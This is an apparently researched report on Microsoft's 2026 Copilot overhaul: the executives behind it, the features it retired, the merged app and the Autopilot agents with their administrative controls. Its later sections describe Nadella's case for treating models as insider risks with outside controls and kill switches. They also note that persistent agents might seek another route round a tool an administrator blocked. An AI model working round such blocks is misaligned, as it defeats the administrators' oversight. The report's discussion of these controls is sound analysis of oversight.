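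Andreou and Lamanna can each change parts of Copilot without the other. Andreou can redesign the app, drop a feature that people ignore, or decide what a new user sees first. Lamanna can change how well Copilot handles a spreadsheet. He also seems to decide which company's models do much of the work in Office, because Parekh reports that he recently had Copilot rely more on OpenAI's models there and that his teams built the software that picks a model for each task. Andreou may therefore need Lamanna to achieve his stated aim of leading model quality in Office, where most paying customers use Copilot.

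### Two accounts of who improved Copilot

Herrera's June profile is about Andreou and never mentions Lamanna. The Information's October article describes Lamanna as the man who "fixed Copilot", and the Chinese retelling mentions Andreou only once, as running Copilot jointly with Lamanna. Someone who read only one of these articles would get quite a wrong idea of how Microsoft works.

Some of the difference comes from how journalists write profiles. Each reporter spoke to the subject and to his current and former colleagues, though Herrera also found critics of Andreou. The timing matters too. Herrera wrote three months after Andreou's promotion, when the super app was on its way, while The Information published its article shortly after Lamanna gained control of Office.

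The two men mostly get credit for different things, though. Herrera credits Andreou with merging the consumer and business teams, cutting surplus versions of Copilot and preparing the super app. The Information credits Lamanna with Copilot's better work inside Office, which began when he argued for buying Anthropic's models. Lamanna has much the stronger claim to that improvement, because he made the argument while Andreou was still working on the consumer chatbot. Andreou may have contributed to it since March, but he can't have started it.

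Lamanna had help too. One of the main improvements was agent mode, which has the models reason for longer about a task in Office. According to 凤凰网, engineers in the Office division developed it, and Lamanna saw that it was better for almost everything and made it the default in the spring. Roslansky was running Office then, and in a farewell message in October, Nadella praised him and his team for adding to what Copilot could do and for bringing product, engineering and design closer together. People are usually generous in such messages, but Roslansky had run the business app as well as Office, and he gets very little attention in either story.

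The Information's headline may also have been influenced by talk about who will succeed Nadella. Parekh and Niiranen both describe Lamanna as a possible next chief executive. Over the past year Nadella has brought Lamanna and several other executives to the quarterly board meetings, and some senior people at Microsoft see this as a way to introduce directors to potential successors, according to 凤凰网. Nadella also meets with Lamanna every week. Asked whether he would like to run a company again, Lamanna said he would in principle, but was enjoying his current job.

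This could affect Andreou, even though it doesn't mean that Nadella is about to leave or has chosen a successor. On paper Andreou and Lamanna are equals, but a colleague who may one day be everyone's boss tends to get his way more often, and more junior employees will be careful about opposing him.

### Who made Copilot Cowork?

The two accounts credit different people with Copilot Cowork, the agent for business customers. Herrera lists its launch among Andreou's work since his promotion in March, and The Next Web repeats this. Parekh, following The Information, writes that Lamanna drove it.

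The dates suggest that Cowork was under Lamanna rather than Andreou. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* reported that week that Lamanna had helped to announce Cowork on 9 March. He was then president of Business & Industry Copilot, the group that made Microsoft's business applications. Nadella promoted Andreou eight days after the announcement.

Herrera may still be right in a narrower sense. Companies often announce software well before most customers can use it, and the product can change a lot in between. If Andreou took over the design of Cowork after his promotion and saw it through to release, he could fairly say that he launched it. He could not fairly say that Cowork was his idea, and Herrera doesn't report him saying so. Neither Herrera nor Parekh describes what either man did on the product from day to day, so the dates are the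 best evidence available.

Others also have a claim on Cowork. Jha was still Lamanna's boss when Microsoft announced it, and its name and purpose are very close to those of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which came out first.

Autopilot, the always-on agent in the super app, has a similar history. Andreou introduced it to the public in September, as a photograph with Bishop's report on the launch shows. But Omar Shahine leads the work on it, and 凤凰网 counts it, like Cowork, among the products of Lamanna's teams. This roughly fits the way Nadella divided the work. Andreou is responsible for the screen where the user hands over a job and checks the result, while Lamanna is responsible for most of the software that opens the right files, applies the company's permissions and carries out each step. If Autopilot sends a confidential spreadsheet to the wrong client, the customer will probably complain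 about Andreou's product, but Lamanna's engineers will probably have to find the cause.

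## What did Microsoft remove or merge, and has it given up on consumers?

Between March and September 2026, Microsoft took Copilot out of parts of Windows, wound it down on Xbox, and merged the consumer and business apps into one. Only the merger was clearly Andreou's project. It removed much of what had made the consumer Copilot different from the business one, and Bloomberg concluded that Microsoft was leaving the market for personal chatbots to its rivals. Bloomberg's conclusion is mostly right about the company's ambitions, but anyone with a personal account can still use Copilot for free.

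### Fewer Copilot buttons in Windows

Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, promised on 20 March to improve the system's quality, interrupt people less and cut back on AI features. By early May, Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Photos and the screenshot app Snipping Tool, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026). In Notepad, it kept the AI functions and only replaced the colourful Copilot logo with a plainer name, "Writing Tools".

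Davuluri made this promise three days after Nadella promoted Andreou, too soon for Andreou to have planned it in his new job. BornCity's *Restructuring at Microsoft's Copilot division; forced Copilot app installation halted* (2026) reported on 18 March that Microsoft had also stopped forcing the Copilot app onto PCs. At most, Andreou supported and continued the scaling back of the icons that Davuluri's group had already begun, although Herrera's profile credits him with it.

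From 14 April, companies could also uninstall the Copilot app from their employees' computers. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) allows this only if the computer also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the employee did not install the app, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. The policy therefore mostly removes unused duplicates and does little for a company that wants no Copilot at all.

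Windows Latest traces the change to the bad year Windows had in 2025, when some security updates left business PCs unable to start. Nadella had said that software wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories, so many users blamed AI for the faults. Some began calling the company "Microslop", a word Microsoft then banned from its official Discord servers. None of this proves that AI-written code caused the faults, but it helps explain why a Copilot button in a screenshot tool annoyed people so much.

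### The end of Copilot on Xbox

Microsoft announced Copilot for Gaming in March 2025 as a companion that would give players tips, coach them and remind them where they had left off. It released a test version in the Xbox apps for phones and PCs, and later on the ROG Xbox Ally handheld. A version for the main consoles was supposed to follow in 2026.

In early May 2026, Asha Sharma, who had become head of Xbox that February, cancelled the console version of Xbox's Copilot and began winding down the phone version. GeekWire noted that her announcement did not mention the PC app or the handheld. Sharma, who had previously run product in Microsoft's CoreAI group, still saw a use for AI at Xbox. She had written a few days earlier that Xbox should use it to solve problems players actually have, such as sharpening graphics and finding new games.

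Thomas Wilde, who writes about games for GeekWire, called the product "a solution looking for a problem" when Microsoft announced it. He later made the more serious complaint that the chatbot took advice from online game guides without crediting them. If players stop visiting those sites, fewer people will write guides and the chatbot will have less to draw on.

Andreou shared Sharma's announcement on X and added that it was critical to "remove Copilot from places where it doesn't live up to its promise". His complaint was that Copilot didn't work well enough on Xbox, not that it never belonged there. He thanked her for "the partnership on this", which suggests they had discussed the decision, though it was hers to announce. He deleted the post shortly afterwards. Windows Latest, which published the text, thought the deletion showed how sensitive Microsoft still was about admitting defeat.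 That is plausible, but neither Andreou nor Microsoft seems to have given a reason, and two months later he made a similar argument to his whole staff.

### One app, two accounts

Andreou told his staff about the merger in the memo of 2 July, and Microsoft published the details on 13 August. GeekWire (2026) reports that the change began with a small group of Windows testers. The new mobile and web versions would start reaching everyone else in mid-August, and the Windows and Mac apps would follow in mid-September.

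Microsoft merged its consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app into a single app called Microsoft Copilot, with one icon. People can use it with a personal account, a work or school account, or both, and can switch between them. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) reports that a colour shows which account they are in. Microsoft promises on its support page that data will not flow between the two accounts, and it told GeekWire that employers cannot see what their staff do in a personal account.

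Microsoft merged the app but kept work and personal data separate. If no data passes between the accounts, Copilot presumably can't warn an employee that a client meeting in a work calendar clashes with a school concert in a personal one. That is inconvenient, but combining the data would be worse, because a hospital could not let a nurse use an assistant that might carry patients' details into a private conversation. The arrangement also meets Foley's objection about architecture better than a full merger would have, because it keeps the old boundary between the two kinds of data.

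Office workers saw little more than a new name, icon and web address. IT departments that had set Recall, the snapshot feature in Windows, to ignore the old Copilot app had to do the same for the new one.

Consumers had to adjust much more. Microsoft moved their chats to the new app and their files to OneDrive, where extra storage costs money. Basic chat remained free, but Microsoft warned that some people would reach the usage limits sooner than before. People who had used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account but no subscription gained access to Copilot chat in it at no extra cost.

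### What consumers lost

Microsoft began retiring several consumer features on 18 August.

| Feature | What it did | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Mico | An animated character for voice conversations | Nothing in ordinary voice chat; Mico now works as a tutor in Learn Live |
| Group chats | Let up to 32 people share a conversation with Copilot | Ordinary one-to-one chats |
| Podcasts | Made audio discussions from websites and documents | Nothing |
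| Deep Research | Searched the web and wrote long reports | Researcher, for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers |

According to Microsoft's support page, each group chat survives as a private conversation with Copilot, containing the user's own messages and creations but not what other people contributed. Members of a family that had planned a holiday in a group chat would each keep only part of the discussion. Redmond Channel Partner (2026), a trade publication, gave the same account on 19 August. Earlier, GeekWire had written that the threads and messages would disappear, and The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) had told readers to copy out anything they wanted to keep. Microsoft revised some of its information after the first announcement, which may explain the difference.

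Deep Research is the odd one on this list. Andreou wanted Copilot to do "real work" and to lose features that weren't catching on, and a tool that reads dozens of web pages and writes a report seems closer to real work than a podcast or a cartoon. Microsoft evidently still thinks the idea is useful, because it offers a similar tool on its more expensive Premium plan. Subscribers to the cheaper Personal and Family plans can open their old reports and save them to Word but can't make new ones. The restriction looks more like a decision about who should pay for an expensive feature than a judgement that nobody wanted it.

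Microsoft took more care with Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. It warned that some people might temporarily lose the feature during the move but said it would return. It planned to move the heaviest users last so that Health would be ready when they arrived.

### The companion Microsoft had wanted to build

Most of the retired features belonged to a strategy that Suleyman had set out the year before. *Your AI Companion* (Suleyman, 2025) described an assistant for quick facts, long debates, and times when "you fancy just downloading after a hard day". Each person's Copilot would have its own style. In October 2025, his division released 12 features meant to carry out this strategy, in what GeekWire thought was probably the group's biggest Copilot update so far.

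Suleyman's team wrote in Microsoft's announcement that "AI should be social, not isolating." In a group chat, Copilot could summarise the discussion, count votes and divide up the tasks. It gained a long-term memory, so someone training for a marathon would not have to mention it every time. A conversation style called Real Talk would challenge the user's assumptions, and Learn Live would teach by asking questions instead of giving answers. Mico listened, reacted and changed colour during voice conversations, and users could switch it off. Suleyman insisted that Microsoft was not chasing screen time.

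The argument for this approach was sensible. If every assistant answers about equally well, as The Next Web puts it, people will choose the one they most enjoy using. Copilot was roughly in that situation, since it shared its models with ChatGPT. But competitors can easily copy a pleasant character, and it can't make up for an assistant that fails at ordinary jobs. Microsoft also promised in the October release that Copilot would search people's Gmail and Outlook, and two months later Nadella's complaint that those connections mostly didn't work became public.

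Microsoft tested the idea only briefly. Mico lasted ten months in its original role, and Mico, group chats and Real Talk were at first available only in the United States. A longer trial might have gone better, though Microsoft's experience with characters gave little reason to expect it. GeekWire described Mico as a successor to Bob, a cartoon house from 1995, the paper clip Clippy and the voice assistant Cortana, all of which Microsoft retired.

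Andreou's role in the companion was more complicated than ending what Suleyman had built. An Associated Press photograph in McDowell News (2025) shows him introducing Mico on stage in Los Angeles in October 2025. PCWorld's *Microsoft kills Copilot’s ‘more human’ conversational mode* (2026) reports that Microsoft had ended Real Talk by 9 March. Nadella had not yet promoted Andreou, but Andreou was already leading the consumer product under Suleyman. He seems to have helped sell the idea and then changed his mind, or perhaps he never believed in it as much as Suleyman did.

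### Has Microsoft left the race?

On 25 September, the day Andreou presented the super app, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was combining the two Copilots into one product for corporate customers. Bloomberg saw this as ceding personal chatbots to OpenAI, Google and now Meta. Gestión's *Microsoft cambia el rumbo de Copilot y se enfoca en el trabajo* (2026) carried the report in Spanish. Rubino (2026) took a similar view in Windows Central the same day, calling the new Copilot a strategic reset in *The AI built for work*.

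People with personal accounts can still chat with Copilot, create images and upload files for free, and they can connect it to their own email and calendar. Microsoft was still promoting Copilot for use at home and at work when Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade*, covered it on 29 September. Some retellings exaggerated the change. קאהאן (2026), in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים*, an article on the Israeli site ynet, wrongly described the merged product as exclusively for business customers and called the change a complete withdrawal from the consumer market. The article reasonably suggests that money was probably the reason, since consumers are very expensive to serve and a business pays $30 a month for each seat.

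Microsoft has given up trying to beat ChatGPT as a personal companion. Its remaining consumer business is built around Microsoft 365. People who reach the free limits can buy a subscription, and the best research tool comes with the most expensive personal plan. Microsoft had signaled this direction in October 2025, the month it launched Mico, by announcing that Copilot Pro subscribers would eventually move to a Microsoft 365 plan, Bloomberg reported. People who just want a chatbot to talk to have less reason to choose Copilot than they did a year ago, though it may be quite useful to those who already write letters in Word and keep photographs in OneDrive.

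*Microsoft Unifies Copilot*, an assessment by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, warned of this result. Most of Microsoft's revenue comes from businesses, so when teams compete for resources, the company tends to put IT administrators' needs first. The firm feared an "enterprise-first product wearing a consumer interface", and thought it would be a serious mistake because people are forming their AI habits now. Those habits matter at work too. Amgen's employees kept using ChatGPT after the company bought them Copilot, and more workers may do the same if they already use ChatGPT at home.

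On the other hand, Copilot had few consumer users to lose compared with ChatGPT. Microsoft doesn't publish the number, but the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that consumer Copilot had 38.5 million monthly users in July 2026, according to GeekWire. ChatGPT had about a billion, so Copilot had less than 4% as many. Sensor Tower's estimate may miss some of the ways people reach Copilot, but no plausible error would close the gap.

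Office workers and consumers now open the same Copilot app, so an outside estimate of its users could rise a great deal without anyone new choosing Copilot at home. The Next Web proposed judging the merger by whether the 38.5 million rises sharply afterwards, which would have been a good test if the apps had stayed separate. The number of people using the app with a personal account would settle the question, but Microsoft doesn't disclose it.

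## How does the new Copilot work, and what limits its agents?

The new Copilot app has three parts. Office workers ask questions and hand over tasks in Home, build small programs in Code, and leave longer jobs to Autopilot, an agent that keeps working after they switch off their laptops. Microsoft limits these agents mainly by controlling which files they can open, where their software runs, and when they must wait for a person's approval. In mid-November 2026, only Home had reached general release, and most of the tools for supervising agents were still in preview.

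### From the Build promise to the September launch

Herrera (2026) revealed in *Microsoft is building a super app* on 29 May that Andreou was leading a project with the slogan "Delivering one Copilot". Microsoft had found that customers disliked switching between its Copilot tools, and it wanted to put the most popular ones in one place. Four days later, at Microsoft's developer conference, Build, Nadella said the app would arrive that summer and combine chat, coding and a function named Autopilot, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft seeks to be AI’s center of gravity again*.

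Microsoft showed the app to corporate customers on 23 September and announced it publicly two days later. Nadella described it as an operating system for work (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*). Copilot still runs on an ordinary computer or phone operating system, so he presumably meant that people would do most of their work in Copilot instead of opening Word or Outlook first.

Most of the features Microsoft announced at the launch were not yet available. Microsoft said that Home and Code would start reaching Frontier, its early-access programme, over the following few weeks, and that Autopilot would enter a private preview at the end of the month. At the time, most customers had only the merged app Microsoft had begun releasing in August.

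### Home: questions, tasks and live files

Copilot opens on Home, a screen that shows users their recent work, suggests things Copilot could help with, and has a single box for typing requests. Users can make requests in two modes, Chat and Cowork. Chat gives a quick answer, and the user then decides what to ask next. Cowork takes a whole task and returns a finished result, such as a customer briefing or the accounts for the end of a financial period, according to launch text by Microsoft's Jared Spataro reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026).

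People often can't tell in advance whether a request is a question or a task, so Microsoft has begun to let Copilot suggest which it is. A system called Auto chooses the AI model and how much effort to apply. For more complex work, it may recommend moving from Chat to Cowork, but the user has to agree first, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Asking the user matters because Cowork does more without supervision and Microsoft charges for it by usage.

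The third piece of Home is Office in Copilot, which puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the app. Copilot can create a document there or change one that a team is already using, and colleagues can edit it at the same time. Their changes also appear in the ordinary Office apps. People should no longer have to copy an answer into Word and then fix the formatting.

Microsoft has also changed how Copilot behaves in the Office apps. Excel now shows what Copilot changed and why, which is a sensible addition after the complaints of 2025, since a wrong formula is easy to miss when only the total is visible. But when Copilot edits a live file, its mistakes can end up in the version the whole team is using rather than a private draft.

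Home will also have a screen called Today, which gathers messages, meetings and tasks, and separates urgent items from those that can wait. It can draft replies and propose changes to the user's schedule. As of September, Microsoft planned to start a private preview of Today in October, according to Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*.

### Code: small programs for people who don't program

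In Code, a user describes a program in ordinary language and Copilot builds it. The result might be a small panel on the desktop, a dashboard for exploring sales figures, or an internal web app for a whole team. Spataro thinks such programs will become as normal in office work as documents, spreadsheets and slides.

Herrera's sources said in May that the super app would connect to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for professional programmers. Microsoft instead gave office workers a separate tool built on the same technology, and its customers' programmers still use GitHub Copilot. That seems right, because an accountant who wants a list of unpaid invoices has little use for most of what a programmer needs.

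The shared technology probably includes the harness, the software that gives a model tools, returns the results to it and keeps the work going. In October, Microsoft (2026) renamed the GitHub Copilot harness the Microsoft Copilot harness and said it was being extended across the company's products. In internal tests with an OpenAI model, agents using this harness passed 10.8 percentage points more of the same tasks than agents using Microsoft's standard harness. The gain was 22.1 points with an Anthropic model, and switching between models made little difference compared with changing the harness.

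These figures come from Microsoft and cover only its own two harnesses, so they don't show how Code compares with a rival's product. They suggest that some of Copilot's earlier weakness came from Microsoft's software, not just from the models it had bought.

Code runs the programs it builds in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can use only what they've been cleared to use. A finished app can run on Copilot Managed Runtime, Microsoft's hosting service, inside the customer's tenant. A tenant is a company's own partition of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and data. Colleagues sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system, and the service keeps earlier versions of the app so someone can undo a bad change.

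All this limits the damage a faulty program can do to other systems, but it can't make the program correct. A tracker running in its sandbox can still miscount the days to a deadline. Companies already have trouble with important spreadsheets whose creators left years ago, and Code will let many more employees create programs that somebody else must later maintain. Quickenden (2026) listed the governance of such programs among the new work for Microsoft's partners in *New Copilot*, a blog post written on launch day.

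### Autopilot and its debt to OpenClaw

Autopilot began as Scout, which Microsoft released in early June as its first product in a new category of always-on agents called Autopilots. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*, people talked to Scout through Teams, and a desktop app gave it access to their browser and to resources on their computer. In September, Microsoft renamed Scout Autopilot, after the category. Agents that companies build for themselves on Azure can also be autopilots, so the name covers several kinds of agent, even though Microsoft had spent six months reducing the number of Copilots.

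The idea comes partly from OpenClaw, the free personal agent that Nadella had asked Andreou's team to match in a secure form. At Build, Nadella brought OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, on stage to announce that it would become part of Windows. Constantin, citing GeekWire, wrote that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, which could mean that Microsoft borrowed ideas, code or both. An office worker's agent handles an employer's data, whereas people who try OpenClaw at home mostly risk their own.

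To set up an Autopilot, the user gives it a name, a look and goals, such as keeping a purchase on schedule or sending a daily status email. The agent works out the user's commitments and regular collaborators, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves it, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026).

An Autopilot runs on its own computer in the cloud. It has a memory, so it can resume a project days later, and an identity separate from the user's, so colleagues can mention it by name in Teams or Outlook. Plug-ins connect it to other business software. In one Microsoft demonstration, Autopilot finds receipts in the user's inbox, builds an expense report, types each item into a web form and checks with the user before submitting it. Copilot Tasks did something similar when it ordered Andreou's cheeseburger, but an Autopilot can keep doing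 such tasks for weeks.

Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, described a progression in which Copilot works with the user, Cowork completes a task the user gives it, and Autopilot keeps going on its own. Quickenden also warned that customers pay for Autopilot by usage, outside the $30 licence.

### How Work IQ finds a company's data

Copilot's model has no information about a company's clients or prices until other software, called Work IQ, gives it the right documents. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025) described Work IQ as a layer built on data, memory and inference. The data includes files, emails and calendars, and the memory comes from the user's earlier dealings with Copilot, as Redmondmag's *Microsoft Expands Copilot's Role in Office, Outlook and Security at Ignite 2025* (2025) explained. Inference presumably covers what the software deduces, such as which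 colleagues the user works with most.

Choosing what to leave out is the difficult part. Spataro wrote that Microsoft 365 gains 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. One salesperson may have hundreds of messages about a single client, many of them out of date. If Work IQ picks last year's price list, even an excellent model will write a confident answer with the wrong prices. Spataro says older ways of connecting software can't match Work IQ's accuracy, but that is a marketing claim, and customers can only really test it on questions that someone already knows the answer to.

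Microsoft has been connecting Work IQ to more data. A preview that opened at the end of September covers Dynamics 365, so Copilot can look up the history of a deal or a customer's support tickets. A companion service, Fabric IQ, supplies figures from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting software, where many companies have already defined terms such as "revenue". These sources will make Copilot more useful to a sales department, but they also give its agents more confidential material to handle.

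### One bid from start to finish

In a request for proposals, a customer invites suppliers to bid for a job. Answering one is slow and repetitive, and the details matter. Spataro names it as a task for Cowork in his launch text. Suppose a university wants 2,000 desks, and a sales manager at a furniture maker has ten days to reply.

The manager begins in Chat by asking what the company offered the university last time. Work IQ searches the old proposal, the emails about it, and perhaps the record of the deal in Dynamics 365. It should find only material the manager is allowed to open. Chat only returns an answer, so the manager has nothing to approve yet, but it would be wise to check the answer against the old proposal.

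The manager then asks for a full reply. Copilot recommends Cowork, and the manager agrees. Cowork reads the university's request, earlier bids and the current price list, then returns a proposal in Word and a workbook of prices in Excel. The task was to draft the bid, so Cowork should not have sent anything to the university. The manager needs to read the whole bid before it goes out.

Sixty questions in the request still need answers from colleagues in transport, finance and legal. The manager asks Code for a tracker that shows who must answer each question and by when. Copilot builds the tracker in its sandbox from the list of questions and any company data the manager connects. The manager tries the tracker, then decides whether to share it with the team.

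Finally, the manager gives Autopilot the goal of getting the bid in on time and approves the plan it proposes. Autopilot reads the messages and files that its permissions cover. It watches the team's channel in Teams, reminds the lawyer about an unanswered question and books a call. If the university accepts bids through a website, Autopilot could fill in the form. The manager would have to approve the final click unless the company's administrators had let the agent act without approval.

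Suppose, however, that the old proposal contained a discount the company no longer gives, and that Cowork copied it into the new one. The manager approves something at nearly every stage, but will probably catch the mistake only by reading the draft. The tracker will show the pricing question as answered, and Autopilot is handling the deadline. Approving a plan takes a few seconds, but checking a forty-page proposal takes an afternoon, and people who have just saved two days of work may not want to do it.

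### What customers could use in November

Most companies could have completed only the first half of that bid in November. Microsoft gave an update on 17 November at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers.

| Part | Plan on 25 September | Status on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Home, with Chat and Cowork | Early access within weeks | Generally available |
| Office in Copilot | Part of Home | Generally available |
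| Code | Early access at the end of September, wider release "in the coming weeks" | General release "in the coming weeks" |
| Copilot Managed Runtime | Public preview | Generally available |
| Autopilot | Private preview at the end of September | Starting to reach Frontier customers |

The wording for Code had hardly changed in almost two months. Office Watch expected its general release in December (*Microsoft Ignite 2026*, 2026). Microsoft had also promised Premium and Pro subscribers a preview by the end of the year.

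Office Watch, an independent site that has covered Microsoft Office since 1996, counted 215 separate features in Microsoft's Ignite announcements. Only 76, or 35%, were generally available, and 51 of those were mainly for developers and customers of Microsoft's cloud services. Another 109 were in preview or restricted to Frontier. Office Watch concluded that very little changed that week for most Microsoft 365 users.

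Some of the features that did arrive weren't new. Cowork had already reached general release as a separate feature, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, so part of November's news was just that it had become easier to find. Office Watch complained that Microsoft had introduced some of its "new" features many times before, and advised readers to "Believe Copilot when you see it". It also warned that "generally available" doesn't mean available to everyone, because a customer may still need another licence.

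Quickenden was far more enthusiastic, and in a September post called the app probably the biggest change to Copilot since its launch. But the post consists mostly of Microsoft's descriptions and pictures, because hardly anyone outside the company had used the product yet. Office Watch's count is more useful to a company deciding what to plan for.

### How administrators can hold an agent back

In Constantin's report on the launch, Andreou said that a great long-running agent needs autonomy and flexibility, and that these qualities make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Administrators have to know who can open which files, and an agent that chooses its own steps is hard to predict.

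Microsoft deals with this partly by giving each long-running agent its own account. If an agent used an employee's login, the records would not show which of them had deleted a file, and a security team could not block the agent without also locking out the employee.

*Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) illustrates this with DocHelper, an agent Geert Baeke built to read documents people email to it and pick out the important details. DocHelper is a custom agent on Azure, not the Autopilot in Copilot, but it too has a Microsoft 365 identity, a mailbox, a Teams account and a human manager. It comes from a blueprint, a template that lists the permissions each copy of the agent will request. An administrator must consent before the agent gets any of them.

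Every agent made from the same blueprint then receives the same basic permissions. This saves a great deal of work, but an administrator who approves one careless blueprint may be approving hundreds of agents. For custom agents like this one, a developer publishes the blueprint, an administrator approves it, and a manager "hires" each agent and runs it (Microsoft, 2026). Some agents that companies make in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can also have accounts with limited permissions, according to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026).

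Permissions protect files only if people set them correctly. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Tony Redmond (2026), who helps write a handbook for Microsoft 365 administrators, called the lack of guardrails when Copilot first launched "staggering" and recalled how freely the AI had searched companies' files in SharePoint. He was describing the old Copilot, but the problem applies just as much to agents. Employees might never come across a salary list left open to the whole company, but software that searches everything they can open probably will, and the permissions will allow it.

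Administrators can also decide who gets an Autopilot and where it runs. They can keep it on Microsoft's cloud computers or let it also use computers their own company manages. The cloud is presumably safer, because it keeps the agent away from whatever else is on an employee's machine.

Another setting determines whether an agent's actions need a person's approval or go through automatically. Automatic approval is attractive because a person who has to approve forty reminders a day will soon stop reading them, but it removes the check before submission that Microsoft shows in its demonstration. A sensible company might allow it for internal reminders but never for payments, if the controls let it set approval separately for each.

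These settings matter more because the agents are persistent. In Microsoft's internal tests, when a tool failed, agents with the new Copilot harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84% to 91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% for agents with the standard harness. Microsoft presents this as resilience, which it is when a website is slow to load, but it is much less welcome when an administrator has blocked the tool and the agent looks for another way to do the task.

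Administrators keep track of a company's agents in a console called Agent 365, which lists each agent's owner and tools. For some agents, it also records what someone asked the agent to do, what it did, and whether it succeeded. The console covers agents from other companies too, including Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Microsoft was extending its identity system to more of these outside agents so that administrators could revoke their access the same way they revoke a Microsoft agent's.

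Customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by Ignite, about six months after the product's launch, according to Microsoft (2026). Many may do very little, since customers can register an agent without using it. Still, no IT department can monitor thousands of agents by reading their logs, and Microsoft is adding software that estimates each agent's risk.

Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes how Microsoft's controls reduce an agent's access as its risk score rises. Some require an E7 licence, which many small organisations don't have. A charity with one part-time IT person would probably benefit more from automatic protection than a bank with a security department, but it is less likely to get it.

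### Nadella's case for trusting models less

Nadella explained the thinking behind such controls on 10 October. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposed that companies treat AI models the way they treat employees who have access to sensitive systems. ("Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI systems that companies already use.)

Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code. Nadella wrote that nobody can yet do this with a large AI model, but that companies are giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take important actions anyway. He concluded that a customer remains responsible for what a model does, whatever its maker has promised, and that companies should separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

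"Insider risk" is the harm that people with access to a company's systems can do. Even a loyal employee can make a mistake or fall for a trick, so companies limit what each person can reach and record what they do. Nadella wanted the same controls on models, though he did not mean that models are necessarily malicious.

Nadella considered two other safeguards and found them insufficient. The first is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He called this kind of openness non-negotiable, but added that the written reasoning doesn't always match what the model is doing. The second is having models check each other, which he also recommended, though a company can end up using one system it doesn't understand to monitor another. The controls therefore have to sit outside the model, where it can't change them, a principle computer security has used since the 1970s.

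Nadella listed seven rules for companies. They should not depend on a single model for anything important, and they should decide for themselves what each model may do. They should keep tamper-proof records, test the system's failures as well as its successes, and have its work checked independently of the model that did it. When something goes badly wrong, they should tell the people affected. The seventh rule, which Constantin (2026) highlighted in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, is that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

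He repeated the argument in Sydney in November, at a Commonwealth Bank event. Mark Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, added a good example from banking, where being brilliant doesn't entitle an analyst to sign for the bank's money. What a person can do and what the bank authorises them to do are separate questions, and Neely thinks most companies currently answer both with one click when they install an AI system.

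The argument is sound, but it also serves Microsoft's interests. Microsoft sells the identity system and the console that Nadella's rules call for. It also offers its rivals' models inside Copilot, so it has a strong reason to present models as interchangeable and not to be trusted too much. The rules mostly concern access, which leaves a large gap. The furniture maker's Autopilot might be allowed to email the university and still send it the wrong price.

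Autopilot follows some of the rules better than others. It has its own identity and limited permissions, and administrators can see how people use it. Revoking an agent's access is fairly close to an emergency brake, although it may leave an order half finished. Independence is harder to achieve because, although Agent 365 sits outside the model, as Nadella wanted, Microsoft makes the agent, the identity system that restricts it and the console that records what it did. A customer who doubts Microsoft's account of an incident would need evidence from another source.

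### Is there outside evidence that the limits hold?

There is some evidence that the limits on Copilot's agents work, but it is thin and much of it is indirect. Baeke's account is the closest to a practical check. Baeke built a custom agent and found that it needed an administrator's consent before it could do anything. But this was one person's test of one agent, and Baeke did not try to break through its limits. Baeke also warned that the code behind such an agent has to do more than people might expect, which leaves room for a company's own developers to make mistakes.

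Customers had little experience to report in November, since Autopilot had only just reached the early-access programme. According to Office Watch, most of the controls for agents were also in preview, including the combined view of each agent's risk and much of what Microsoft had announced for Entra and Agent 365. Office Watch suggested that administrators start testing the controls in a separate tenant, away from real company data, to be ready when Microsoft finished them.

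Spending quotas are the best sign of a limit working in ordinary use. Chris Regan, whose company B&R Business Solutions sells Microsoft products in New Jersey, told Millward that it sets quotas for clients who use agents. Some employees reach theirs a week into the month and ask for more, including people Regan would never have expected to use agents at all. The quotas evidently do stop people, since they have to ask for more. But a spending cap is the easiest limit to check, because everyone notices when the credits run out. If an agent reads a file it shouldn't have access to, nobody may notice until someone looks through the records.

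## Which AI models run inside Copilot, and what do they cost Microsoft?

Copilot runs mostly on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, while Microsoft's own models do a growing number of narrower jobs, such as generating images for PowerPoint. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models at no extra cost but is on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year, according to Parekh's summary of the October article in The Information. This gives Microsoft a strong reason to use Claude only for work that cheaper models can't do as well.

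### How Lamanna won the argument for Claude

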